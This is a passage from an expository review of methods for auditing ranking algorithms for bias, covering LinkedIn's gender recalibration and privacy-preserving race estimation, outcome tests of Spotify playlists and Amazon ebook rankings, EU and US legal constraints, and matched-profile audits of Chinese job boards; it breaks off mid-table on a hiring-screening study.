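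One objection to recalibrating scores by gender is that it can lower a person's rank because of how others of the same gender turned out. Suppose men with a score of 0.50 succeed 45% of the time, because half of them have a true chance of 0.50 and the other half 0.40. Recalibration gives them all 0.45. A man whose true chance is 0.50 now ranks below a woman with an accurate score of 0.48, although the original algorithm had put them in the right order. The correction still improves the ranking on average.

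LinkedIn takes this kind of objection seriously elsewhere. To protect privacy, a company can falsify some members' recorded gender and still estimate the overall gap quite well. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues reject using such data to correct scores, because the company would then know that it was giving some individuals the wrong score. Recalibration with perfect data also gives some people the wrong score, since some of the original scores were right, but in that case nobody can identify those people.

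Recalibration also copies any bias in the outcome it predicts. On the hypothetical job site, recruiters ignore half of all women at random. Suppose the site's algorithm correctly scored everyone by their chance of doing well in the job. Recalibrating those scores to predict replies, using the same procedure LinkedIn used to help women on People Also Viewed, would halve every woman's score explicitly because she is a woman.

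InstaJobs shows that this is plausible. The simulated correction took notifications away from women, who had applied less often or attracted less attention from recruiters than men with the same score. Yu and Saint-Jacques cite evidence that women are more hesitant to apply than similarly qualified men. If this caused the gap, LinkedIn's principle would have required the company to tell women about fewer jobs because they were less confident.

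LinkedIn's argument is therefore strongest when the platform would be happy to defend the outcome being predicted. In that case, refusing to use gender leaves a known error in place. When the outcome reflects prejudice or lack of confidence, greater accuracy is a weak justification for using gender.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

Accuracy matters less under the law than it does to LinkedIn. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at the company noted in 2023 that there was no clear legal process for corrections that use demographic data.

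In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers and employment agencies from discriminating by sex, race and several other characteristics. In 1991 Congress added a ban on adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, based on those characteristics. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make the scores more accurate. It covers both recalibrated scores and separate thresholds, which DiCiccio and colleagues treat as equivalent.

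The Supreme Court had already considered accurate group averages in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that they do, but ruled the policy illegal because Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man. This is the same objection as the one about the man with a true chance of 0.50.

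These rules may not apply to People Also Viewed, which suggests profiles to read and doesn't select job applicants. They are a greater concern for an algorithm that helps recruiters find candidates. Even for such an algorithm, it is debatable whether a ranking score is an "employment-related test" and whether a platform counts as an employment agency.

Federal pressure on American companies to fix unintended gaps has also eased. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral practices that have unequal effects. The order did not reduce the legal risk of using gender to correct these gaps.

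The European Union's highest court took a similar view of group averages in *Test-Achats* (2011). It struck down an exception in EU law that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different prices if reliable statistics justified it. EU law also prohibits direct sex discrimination in access to employment, with limited exceptions, including some forms of positive action.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to look for bias. It classes many recruitment systems as high-risk and allows their developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Equality law still determines whether developers may give people different scores because of that data.

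A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping gender out of the scores and using it only to measure a gap and search for better features. On People Also Viewed, this approach closed only about a fifth of the gap.

### Testing for race without knowing anyone's race

All of these studies concern gender because LinkedIn had little data on anything else. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) explains that too few members had answered the company's voluntary survey to test its algorithms for racial bias, and that those who had weren't typical of the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of US members had answered the survey, and describes a system that LinkedIn now uses to run the list test without storing anyone's race.

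The system uses census tables to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, based on the member's surname and postcode. One team at LinkedIn holds these estimates and another holds the rankings and outcomes. The two teams combine their data in encrypted form and decrypt only the totals, so neither team sees a member's identity, estimated race and outcomes together.

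The list test then has to work with probabilities. Instead of selecting pairs in which a member of group a ranks directly above a member of group b, it uses every pair of neighbours and weights each one by the chance that it is such a pair:

average lead of a over b = Σ (Y_i − Y_{i+1}) P_i(a) P_{i+1}(b) / Σ P_i(a) P_{i+1}(b).

Here P_i(a) is the estimated probability that the person at rank i belongs to group a. As in the InstaJobs study, the researchers divide each outcome by the list's best possible score.

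Osoba and colleagues report one result from this test, for an unnamed system that ranks members. To have enough pairs, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with all other members. In the top six ranks, they found no significant sign that the algorithm had placed either group too low. They don't report the size of the differences or the number of lists.

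They also go too far in calling a ranking fair if it satisfies all the inequalities. A biased ranker can pass the list test even when the auditor knows everyone's group, and it is more likely to pass when the auditor has to estimate the groups.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the system gives each person only a 70% chance of being in one group and a 30% chance of being in the other. A higher-ranked neighbour normally leads by 0.05. The ranker penalises A, so someone from B directly above someone from A trails by 0.05, while someone from A directly above someone from B leads by 0.15. An auditor who knew everyone's group would measure a lead of −0.05 for B above A and fail the ranker. But if the auditor has only the probabilities and weights the pairs by them, only about a third of the weight for "B above A" falls on true B-above-A pairs, so the estimated lead is +0.034 and the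 ranker passes.

Osoba and colleagues warn that uncertain estimates of people's groups pull measured differences towards zero. In the list test, uncertain estimates can even turn a failure into a pass, because they mix in pairs from other combinations of groups, which usually have positive leads. The researchers chose their privacy settings on the basis that the highest group probability was below 82.5% for nine in ten members, so such uncertainty is common in their data.

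They checked the system on 40,000 artificial lists with known gaps between neighbours, and the encrypted calculation recovered the gaps to within 0.0003. But they assigned the racial probabilities at random, unrelated to the outcomes, so every combination of groups had the same gaps. The check therefore shows that the encryption doesn't distort the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the test would detect a ranker that treated one group worse.

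The test also assumes that the races of neighbouring candidates are independent, although an algorithm may well place people from the same area next to each other. It excludes members outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

The researchers have also designed a version of the score test for race, but LinkedIn hadn't deployed it when they wrote. If the test revealed a gap, the correction used for People Also Viewed would be difficult to apply. That correction changes each member's score according to their group, and Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues had ruled out doing that with group data the company knew was wrong for some members.

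## Outcome tests of music and shopping rankings

Most outsiders cannot run the tests that LinkedIn ran, because they have neither the scores nor the outcomes. Occasionally, an outsider can see a platform's ranking and how the ranked items later performed. Economists have used such data to look for bias between kinds of seller, such as record labels or hotel chains. They usually suspect a profit motive, because a platform may earn more when one group's products sell.

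### Spotify's New Music Friday

Spotify publishes a weekly playlist called New Music Friday in each country where it operates. In 2017 each list had 50 new songs, chosen and ranked by Spotify's curators, and the order stayed the same all week. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) used these lists to test two complaints about Spotify. Independent record labels feared that it would favour the major labels, which together owned about 6% of the company in 2018. Critics complained that men dominated its most popular playlists.

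The researchers took the top 20 songs from each list in 26 countries between April and December 2017. This gave them 14,747 entries, of which 66% were from major labels and 21% were by women. They recorded whether each song entered the country's daily top 200 within a year, and how many streams it had on the days it was there. They then fitted the regression

success = β·rank + α₁·Independent + α₂·Women + country constant + error.

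The coefficient α₁ compares independent songs with major-label songs that the curators gave the same rank. If it is negative, the curators ranked independent songs higher than their later success justified.

| Difference | Chance of reaching the top 200 | Log of streams |
|---|---|---|
| Independent label instead of major | −8.2 points | −0.96 |
| By women instead of men | −3.6 points | −0.68 |
| One place lower in the list | −3.8 points | −0.49 |

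Independent songs and songs by women both did worse than other songs in the same place, so by this test the curators had favoured the artists they had been suspected of neglecting. Dividing each gap in log streams by the effect of one place puts the advantage at about two places for independent songs and 1.4 places for songs by women.

Aguiar and colleagues also estimated how much extra weight the curators gave to each group. If curators rank an independent song expected to get 100,000 streams above a major-label song expected to get 125,000, they must value an independent stream at least 1.25 times as much as a major-label one. Pairs with the major-label song on top give an upper limit. Across all the lists, the curators behaved as if an independent stream were worth 1.40 to 1.45 major-label streams, and a stream of a woman's song were worth 1.08 to 1.17 streams of a man's.

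The result for women is the weaker of the two. The gap appears only in places 11 to 20, and it depends on which songs count as women's. The main analysis counts a song only if both of its first two artists are women or mixed groups. If songs with one woman among the first two artists also count, the estimated weight falls to between 1.00 and 1.03, which is indistinguishable from equal treatment.

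The test also takes listeners' tastes as given, so curators who ranked women lower to suit prejudiced listeners would pass.

### A song's appeal and the boost from its place

Songs on a playlist, like search results, get a boost from being ranked higher. If this boost fully explained why higher-ranked songs did better, the ranks would be no evidence of what the curators expected, and the test would have no basis. Aguiar and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that the boost explains only about half of the link between rank and streams. The other half reflects the curators' ability to predict which songs people will like. Consistent with this, artists who had been more popular in 2016 tended to be ranked higher in 2017.

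*A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) makes a similar split using much the same data. Curators in different countries often rank the same song differently, which allows a comparison of that song's streams at different ranks. Ranking a song one place lower reduced its log streams by 0.126. With this effect of rank removed, log streams still fell by 0.106 per place because the lower songs were less appealing. The effect of rank therefore accounts for 54% of the combined fall of 0.232. The method may overstate this effect, since curators probably rank a song higher in countries where they expect people to like it more.

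If a high place boosts streams equally for both groups, the boost cancels out when an auditor compares songs in the same place. But it still affects the estimated size of the favour. The estimate of two places for independent songs comes from dividing by the whole fall in streams from one place to the next, although only about half of that fall reflects appeal. Dividing by that half alone should roughly double the estimate, and Reimers and Waldfogel get 4.2 places.

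Major labels may also have promoted their songs more heavily after the lists came out. Aguiar and colleagues found nearly the same gaps when they counted only streams from the week a song was on the list, and the gaps remained when they adjusted for the followers of other playlists that had added the song. Neither check fully accounts for advertising outside Spotify. Such advertising would undermine the test if the curators' job was to put the best songs first, because they would have been right to ignore it and the test would wrongly suggest that they favoured independent labels. If they were instead supposed to maximise streams, they should have allowed for the advertising.

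### Fifth place in different weeks

A more basic problem is that New Music Friday is a listwise ranking, but the regression treats every fifth place in a country alike.

Suppose that in busy weeks, major labels supply 80% of the songs in fifth place, and any song there gets 100,000 streams. In quiet weeks they supply 40%, and any song there gets 50,000. Over equal numbers of busy and quiet weeks, major-label songs in fifth place average about 83,000 streams and independent ones 62,500. The curators would appear to favour independent labels, even though within each week major-label and independent songs in fifth place did equally well. Adding a constant for each list to the regression would remove this error, but the published regression has constants only for countries.

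The published figures also allow a rough version of Roth and colleagues' comparison of neighbours. An independent song was 8.2 percentage points less likely to reach the top 200 than a major-label song in the same place, and each place further down the list lowered a song's chance by 3.8 points. An independent song was therefore about 4.4 points less likely to reach the top 200 than a major-label song directly below it. Curators who wanted only hits should have swapped the two, and correcting for the boost a song gets from a higher place would strengthen this conclusion. The gap for songs by women was 3.6 points, slightly less than the effect of one place, so the uncorrected comparison shows no bias. These calculations pool different weeks, whereas a proper version would compare neighbours within each week's list.

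### The record companies' own playlists

In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) suggest that Spotify might favour independent labels because, as people in the industry widely believe, their music costs it less in royalties. They followed 519,810 new songs across 3,267 playlists between 2017 and early 2020. Spotify ran some of the playlists, major labels ran others, and third parties, many of them independent labels, ran the rest.

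About 2.1% of the major-label songs reached Spotify's global top 200 within a year, compared with 0.14% of the independent ones, so major-label songs were about 15 times as likely to become hits. The difference in promotion was roughly as large on the major labels' own playlists, where major-label songs were 13 times as likely as independent ones to get onto a list with at least 500,000 followers. On playlists run by Spotify or third parties, they were at most 2.6 times as likely to get onto a large list.

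The outcome test compares songs that received the same amount of promotion, measured by the follower counts of the playlists that carried them. Follower counts have a fixed scale, so this test largely avoids the problem of comparing songs ranked fifth in different weeks. At every level of promotion by Spotify, major-label songs were more likely to become hits than independent ones.

The major labels' own playlists had a gap in the same direction, about a third as large. Major labels are unlikely to be biased against their own songs, so something else, such as advertising, must also affect the test's results. If it affects Spotify's playlists equally, about two-thirds of Spotify's gap could still be favouritism. Aguiar and colleagues cautiously conclude that Spotify favoured independent music, at least relative to the major labels' curators.

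Independent songs' share of all this promotion rose from 38% to 55% over the period. Far more independent songs were also being tried out on the playlists, so the rise alone isn't evidence of bias.

### When a shop ranks its own products

Self-preferencing occurs when a platform ranks its own products above comparable ones from other sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 partly over this practice. But supermarkets also give their own brands good shelf space, and few people object, so an auditor needs a definition of bias that doesn't cover every shop that promotes its own brands.

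Reimers and Waldfogel define bias in terms of surplus. Consumer surplus is what buyers gain from their purchases beyond the price they pay, and seller surplus is the sellers' combined profit. Some rankings are best for buyers and others are best for sellers. The compromises between them form a frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing. They call a ranking biased if it favours some products and so leaves buyers and sellers below that frontier.

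In their model, a platform on the frontier sorts products by

κ₁·ln(price) + κ₂·δ,

where δ is a product's appeal at its current price, leaving aside any boost from its place. If κ₁ is zero, the ranking is the best one for buyers. If κ₁ equals κ₂, it comes very close to maximising total revenue, which equals seller surplus when an extra sale costs nothing, as with ebooks. A biased platform adds a bonus, ψ, for the products it favours.

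Commissions can create such a bonus. Suppose an outside seller's product would bring in $10 per hundred viewers in first place, while the platform's own product would bring in $6 there. If the platform takes a 15% commission, it earns $1.50 from the outside product and $6 from its own. It will want to put its own product first, although total sales would be higher with the outside product first.

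This definition resembles Roth and colleagues' idea of an unbiased ranker, but it allows price to matter as well as popularity. An expensive product can deserve the same place as a cheap one that sells more copies. An outcome test based on the number of sales therefore has to compare products with the same place and price.

### Comparing the two tests

Researchers without sales data usually predict each product's rank from its price, reviews and other visible features, then check whether the platform's own products rank higher than predicted. Economists call this conditioning on observables. It is a benchmark test with adjustments, so it can fail when the platform has information that the auditor doesn't.

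Reimers and Waldfogel simulated 200 markets at a time, each with 50 products. The platform could see two features that predicted sales, while the auditor could see only one. The platform's own products tended to be better on the hidden feature in some simulations and worse in others.

The outcome test gave the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 78% for conditioning on the visible feature. When there was no bias, conditioning correctly found none in only 13% of cases. When the bias was about a third of a standard deviation of sales, it indicated bias in the wrong direction in 29% of cases. The outcome test's only mistakes were failures to detect small biases.

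The simulation's design favours the outcome test. A high place gives every product the same proportional boost, and the outcome is exactly what an unbiased platform would maximise. The products in every market also come from the same distribution, so the tenth place is about equally hard to get in each market, which may not be true of real lists.

Reimers and Waldfogel then applied both tests to real rankings.

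| Ranking and group | Conditioning on observables | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ebooks on its Kindle Daily Deal page, 2022 | 5.2 places too high | Too high: half the sales of other ebooks with the same place and price |
| Chain hotels on Expedia, 2013 | 0.6 places too low | 1.8 places too low |
| Major-label songs on New Music Friday, 2017 | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

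The tests' results differ most for Spotify. Major-label songs ranked higher than expected from the artist's past streams and musical features such as tempo, but they also did better than other songs at the same rank. The curators had probably noticed something about these songs that those measures don't capture.

Both tests indicate that Amazon favoured its own ebooks, but they give different estimates of how much. Reimers and Waldfogel converted the sales gap into places and estimated that an unbiased ranking would multiply an Amazon ebook's place number by 42.9. That would put any Amazon ebook ranked second or lower at the bottom of a page of about 50. They also report a bias of 42.9 places from a version without logarithms, and the repeated number may be a mistake. Their full model gives a more plausible result, in which removing the bias moves Amazon's ebooks from an average place of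 17.5 to 41.1. Using this model, they estimate that the bias cost buyers 3.3% of their surplus and sellers 5.3% of their revenue.

The ebook sales figures are estimates from an outside firm, Bookstat, which infers them from Amazon's published sales ranks. These estimates may not separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that covers nearly all of Amazon's own ebooks. If they undercount loans, Amazon's ebooks were more popular than they appear, and the test exaggerates the bias.

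Expedia owns no hotels, so that result isn't about self-preferencing. Its advantage is that Expedia shuffled lists, which let the researchers measure the boost from a high place directly. The paper's text gives slightly larger biases (0.67 and 2.1 places) than its results table. The estimated harm was tiny, at 0.06% of consumer surplus and 0.23% of revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel describe all these results more as illustrations of their method than as findings about the platforms.

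### The same product from a different seller

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) found almost no self-preferencing in Amazon's search results. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon shows a single listing and chooses one seller as the default. The default seller, who makes an estimated 80% to 90% of the sales, changes often and is sometimes Amazon itself. The study tested whether a product became more visible in searches when Amazon was its default seller.

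The test measured a product's visibility by combining its positions in the results of a million common searches, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions that attract more clicks. It covered 2,276 products in Germany, France and the United Kingdom from May 2020 to January 2021. The test conditions on observables, but it compares each product with itself, so hidden differences in quality between products can't distort the result.

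On average, best-selling products were 11% to 39% more visible, depending on the country, when Amazon was the default seller. But Amazon tended to be the default for products that were selling well. After adjusting for sales rank, price, reviews, fast delivery and the seller's rating, the researchers estimated an advantage of only 1.6% across the three countries, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to +8%.

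Only one of the eight samples, best-sellers in France, showed a significant advantage (4.9%). Even if Amazon had treated all sellers alike, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result in eight independent samples.

A second study compared products from Amazon Basics, one of Amazon's own brands, with similar products that other sellers offered exclusively. After adjustments, the Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible.

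The adjustment for sales rank may hide some favouritism. If Amazon moves a product up the search results, the product sells more, and its improved sales rank then seems to justify the higher place. The adjustment for fast delivery could also hide some, because Amazon nearly always qualified for its Prime delivery label and other sellers often didn't. Jürgensmeier and Skiera treat fast delivery as a legitimate reason for a higher place. Of the 300 British shoppers they surveyed, 58% said that fast delivery influenced their choices, and only 9% said that the seller's identity did.

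They also point out that outcome tests can mislead because sales can depend on things other than the ranking, such as advertising elsewhere. If Amazon promoted its own ebooks by email, they would sell more than others ranked in the same position, and an auditor might miss that Amazon had also ranked them too high.

The search results don't contradict the ebook finding, because Amazon could favour its products on one page and not on another. Its search ranking has also changed since then. Reimers and Waldfogel cite later research by Waldfogel, which found that Amazon's own brands fell ten places in search results after the European Union put the company under stricter rules in September 2023. Either Amazon had favoured its brands before the rules, or it overcorrected.

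### Self-preferencing as a question of fairness

Those rules come from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to a few very large companies that it calls gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products more favourably than "similar services or products of a third party". Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. But the ban doesn't specify when two products are similar.

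Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that this is the same problem as defining fair treatment of men and women, with ownership by the platform in place of gender. Haupt rejects requiring the platform to ignore ownership, because two products can match on every recorded feature and still appeal differently to buyers. If buyers prefer the platform's product because they trust its delivery, ranking it higher may serve them well.

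Under Haupt's definition, products are similar if buyers would respond to them equally in the same place. Let R be a product's place, A whether the platform owns it, C the competing products, and Y′ the predicted response to the product in each possible place. A ranking is free of self-preferencing if

R is independent of A, given Y′ and C.

Ownership may therefore affect a product's rank only by changing the predicted response. The predictions must also be correct on average for products with the same features, owner and competitors. This is stricter than predictive parity, because a platform can't give good and bad products the same prediction when their recorded features distinguish them.

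Haupt proposes that platforms demonstrate compliance in three steps:

1. Measure how closely each feature is related to ownership. Features above a published limit, which might include delivery by the platform, may help to predict buyers' responses but may not affect the ranking in any other way.
2. Show that the predictions are accurate, preferably by ranking products at random in a small share of searches, such as 0.01%.
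3. Show that the declared ranking rule, using those predictions, reproduces the rankings that users actually saw.

The second step checks the platform's claims against outcomes, which would make it hard to justify a high ranking with an invented prediction. But 0.01% of ten million searches is only 1,000, too few to check predictions for many kinds of product. In the last step, Haupt also counts a failure to find a significant mismatch as evidence of compliance, so a platform could benefit from having less data. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the platform to show that any mismatch is smaller than some limit. Haupt hasn't applied the procedure to a real platform.

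The definition can also miss bias in the chosen outcome, a common problem with outcome tests. If buyers prefer Amazon's products partly because of labels and advertising that Amazon controls, a ranking that correctly predicts their clicks will add to Amazon's advantage and still pass the test.

Haupt would apply the same rule to AI shopping assistants, whose developers may earn money from some of the shops the assistants recommend. The auditor would have to examine which shops an assistant considered, as well as what it suggested.

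### Data for outside researchers

Conditioning on observables requires only data that any customer can see, such as ranks, prices and reviews. An outcome test also requires each item's sales, clicks or streams. To measure a bias in ranks, or to estimate how much it harms buyers, a researcher must also know how much a higher rank increases sales. Estimating that requires shuffled lists or items whose ranks change over time.

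Researchers have to fill in missing outcomes when a platform doesn't provide the data. About 65% of the entries in the first Spotify study never reached a top 200 chart, so their streams are unknown. The study estimated a gap of 0.86 in log streams between major-label and independent songs at the same rank. Reimers and Waldfogel gave every song with missing data the lowest number of streams they had observed, and estimated a gap of 0.39 from a somewhat larger sample. The direction of the gap therefore looks more reliable than its size.

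The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. In the first version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel (2023) expected this to make their tests easy to run. They were less confident in their 2024 revision, because the research must concern "systemic risk" to the EU and it was unclear whether self-preferencing qualified.

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The platforms covered include Amazon's shop and LinkedIn. The Act's list of systemic risks includes discrimination and consumer protection but not self-preferencing. A researcher therefore has a clearer case for testing LinkedIn for gender bias than for testing how Amazon ranks its own brands. The Amazon request would have to argue that the practice harms consumers.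 Platforms can ask the authorities to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets.

Even when a request succeeds, researchers get only data that the platform already has. The Act doesn't require a platform to shuffle its lists for them, so they may get the sales figures for an outcome test but have no reliable way to measure how much a high rank increases sales. The European Commission has an advantage over researchers because it can demand data and explanations of algorithms when it enforces the ban on self-preferencing.

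## Audits that count places or compare matched profiles

Outsiders who can't get sales, replies or hiring records can still see who appears in a list and where. Most audits of rankings therefore don't use outcomes. Some measure how many places, or how much attention, each group receives. In others, researchers create pairs of profiles that differ only in gender or race and compare how the platform treats them.

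### Counting places in LinkedIn's recruiter search

Recruiters use LinkedIn's Talent Search to find candidates for a job. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, audited it without the company's permission, using a $170-a-month subscription. They collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred gender from first names. Some searches were plain job titles, such as "civil engineer". Others copied the requirements of real job adverts and were narrow enough that the researchers could see the whole list.

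Their first metric is the deviation from group proportions:

deviation at rank k = p − n/k.

Here p is a group's share of all the search results, and n is the number of its members among the first k. If women are 30% of the results but 5 of the first 25, their deviation is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

The other metric, MinSkew@k, comes from LinkedIn. It takes the logarithm of a ratio for each group and keeps the lowest:

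Skew@k = ln[(n/k) / p], and MinSkew@k = the smallest Skew@k of any group.

In the same example, the women's skew is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 and the men's is ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.13, so MinSkew@25 is −0.41. A MinSkew of zero would mean exact proportions.

In nearly every search based on a job advert, women held less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page. Behzad and colleagues also estimated the average MinSkew from 328 rankings across 72 searches.

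| Places counted | Average MinSkew | Worst-off group's places, relative to its share |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

LinkedIn reported in 2019 that its average MinSkew@100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011 after it began reordering results by gender. The reordering keeps the number of women in the first k places within one of their proportional share. The outside estimate of −0.213 is much closer to LinkedIn's earlier figure.

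Behzad and colleagues show that the averages differ significantly from −0.011, but an unbiased ranker's averages would too. MinSkew is negative whichever group is underrepresented, so chance alone pushes it below zero. If a search drew candidates at random from a large pool that was 30% women, its MinSkew would average about −0.22 at rank 25 and −0.09 at rank 100. The observed values are lower than that, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The better evidence of a gap is that women were so consistently the underrepresented group.

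The gender gaps shrink further down any ranking, because the first k candidates include more of the list as k grows, and the deviation is exactly zero once they include all of it. The researchers infer from the shrinking gaps that LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender, but the gaps would shrink without an adjustment too.

The auditors also repeated searches over five days and measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top k who had dropped out by a later day. In the top 25 and top 50, women's churn was about seven percentage points higher than men's. The auditors couldn't tell whether the women who dropped out had found jobs or the algorithm had moved them down.

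The results may not apply to recruiters' searches in general. Most of the 12 searches with nearly complete data were for software, data or design jobs, and the subscription hides anyone too distant from the account holder's network. Both metrics use the search results as the candidate pool, so they can't detect any women LinkedIn left out before ranking.

### Eighty men and twenty women

Counting places doesn't show whether the women near the bottom should have ranked higher. Suppose a search returns 80 men and 20 women. Strong candidates have a 60% chance of doing well in the job and weak ones a 30% chance. In one version of the pool, 24 men and 6 women are strong, so the groups are equally good on average. In another, 28 men and 2 women are strong.

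| Strong candidates | Order | Women in the top 30 | Half the places? | Share of the pool? | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 men, 6 women | By true chance | 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 24 men, 6 women | Woman, man, woman, man | 15 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 28 men, 2 women | By true chance | 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 28 men, 2 women | One woman in every five places | 6 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

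The first ranking is accurate for both groups, so men and women with the same score do equally well. It fails an equal-share test because women hold 6 of the top 30 places instead of 15.

The second ranking reverses the result. Women and men alternate for the first 40 places, each group ordered from strongest to weakest. All six strong women are in the first 12 places, so from 13th place on, each weak woman is directly above a strong man. An auditor with outcome data would find that those men do better than the women directly above them by 30 percentage points, and conclude that the ranker held men to a higher standard.

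MinSkew measures against women's share of the pool, so it doesn't require half the places to go to women when they are a fifth of the candidates. But it is still only a sound test if the groups in the pool are equally strong. When they aren't, as in the third ranking, an accurate order has a MinSkew@30 of −1.10. The fourth ranking corrects the shares by placing four weak women above strong men. LinkedIn's 2019 method would require much the same order, and that order would fail the outcome test that the company later adopted as its default.

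But if the algorithm underrates women and the groups are equally strong, reordering by share moves the list towards the right order. An auditor needs outcomes, or some other measure of merit, to tell which case applies.

An outcome test of Talent Search would show whether women ranked just below men were better prospects than those men. It would need data on recruiters' messages, candidates' replies, which candidates appeared on screen and, preferably, later hires. It would also need to correct for position effects. LinkedIn has much of this data, but Behzad and colleagues had none of it.

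### Weighing places by attention

A place near the top is worth more than one further down, so many audits measure exposure instead of counting places equally. With attention weights w that add up to 1, women's exposure is

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_J P_J,

where P is the probability that the person in that place is a woman. It is 0 or 1 if the auditor knows everyone's gender.

The weights assigned to each place can determine whether an audit finds that a ranking favors men or women. Suppose three men and three women appear in the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man. If each place gets half as much attention as the one above it, women receive 44% of the attention. If each gets 80% as much, they receive 53%.

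In the test by Sapiezynski and colleagues, the auditor looks for an attention curve that would give each group its proportional exposure, instead of assuming one, and then checks whether real users' attention follows it. In the example, exposure would be proportional if each place got about 62% of the attention of the one above. If users lose interest much faster than that, women get too little exposure. If no plausible curve gives proportional exposure, the ranking fails the test.

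Exposure measures have several advantages over outcome tests. They don't rely on replies from recruiters, who may be prejudiced. An outsider can use them without waiting months to learn who did well. They also count candidates at the bottom of the list, who have no outcomes because nobody scrolled down to them. And exposure is the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know whether women are getting fewer opportunities, whatever the reason.

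The main objection to exposure measures is that they don't account for differences in qualification, as the four rankings show. A shortfall in exposure may come from the algorithm, from the pool or from unequal opportunities years earlier, and these causes have different remedies.

People's views of fairness seem to depend on such causes too. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about group differences. When they learned that models trained separately on each group had different accuracy, they tended to rate a combined model as fairer if it kept that difference. This is only weak support for rejecting equal shares, because participants were judging diagnostic accuracy, not access to jobs.

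### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

Researchers can remove differences in qualification by inventing the candidates. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created 2,240 paired profiles on China's four largest job boards in 2020 and 2021. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, pay and desired job, and differed only in declared gender and a name to match. On each board, the pairs covered 35 types of job, four cities and two age groups.

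The researchers put both profiles in a pair online at the same moment and recorded the jobs that the board recommended. Every two weeks, for three rounds, they used each profile to apply to its top ten recommendations, to see how the lists changed as the algorithm learned from the applications and recruiters' reactions.

On average, the two lists shared 87.6% of their recommended jobs, and the other 12.4% of each list was unique to one gender.

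| Difference in recommended jobs | Among jobs only one gender saw | Among all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.54% higher for men | 0.2% higher for men |
| Experience required | 7.19% higher for men | 0.9% higher for men |

Jobs that only women saw were also more likely to ask for patience, carefulness or an attractive appearance, while jobs that only men saw more often mentioned leadership and working under pressure.

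These gaps existed in the first lists, before the profiles had applied for anything or recruiters had seen them. Since the profiles were otherwise identical, the algorithms must have used gender or the name. Zhang and Kuhn note that Chinese law allows this. Later rounds slightly increased the stereotyped wording but had little effect on the other gaps.

The gaps are small partly because every pair was looking for the same narrow kind of job. The design also can't detect bias that works through real differences between men's and women's CVs. If an algorithm marked down everyone with a career break, the two profiles in a pair would still get the same recommendations, although more women than men take such breaks.

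An outcome test would show whether the different recommendations suited the people who received them. Invented candidates can't provide that evidence, because they have no true ability and can't take a job. The auditor would need to know how real men and women fared after applying to the jobs recommended to them. Comparing neighbours in one list wouldn't work either, because the whole list belongs to one person. The auditor would have to test predictive parity instead, using scores that mean the same thing for every job seeker.

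The two methods can give different answers because a matched-profile audit measures whether gender changed the result, while an outcome test measures whether the predictions were equally accurate for women and men. An algorithm that correctly predicts employers' prejudice against women fails the matched-profile audit because it treats otherwise identical profiles differently by gender, but it passes an outcome test based on hiring.

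For LinkedIn's People Also Viewed, the matched-profile audit and the outcome test disagree in the opposite direction. The original model ignored gender, so it would have passed a matched-profile audit, but it failed the outcome test. After LinkedIn corrected the model by gender, it passed the outcome test but would have failed a matched-profile audit.

Fake profiles are also hard to create on some platforms. Behzad and colleagues tried the method on LinkedIn, but the site's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

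### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses internal data from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers by having them play online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The algorithm for each position scores applicants and recommends those above 0.5. Employers usually reject the rest without looking at them.

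The researchers applied the standard that US agencies use to decide which hiring practices to investigate. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The practice has an adverse impact on the group if the ratio is below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") and the difference is statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Impact ratio, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact |
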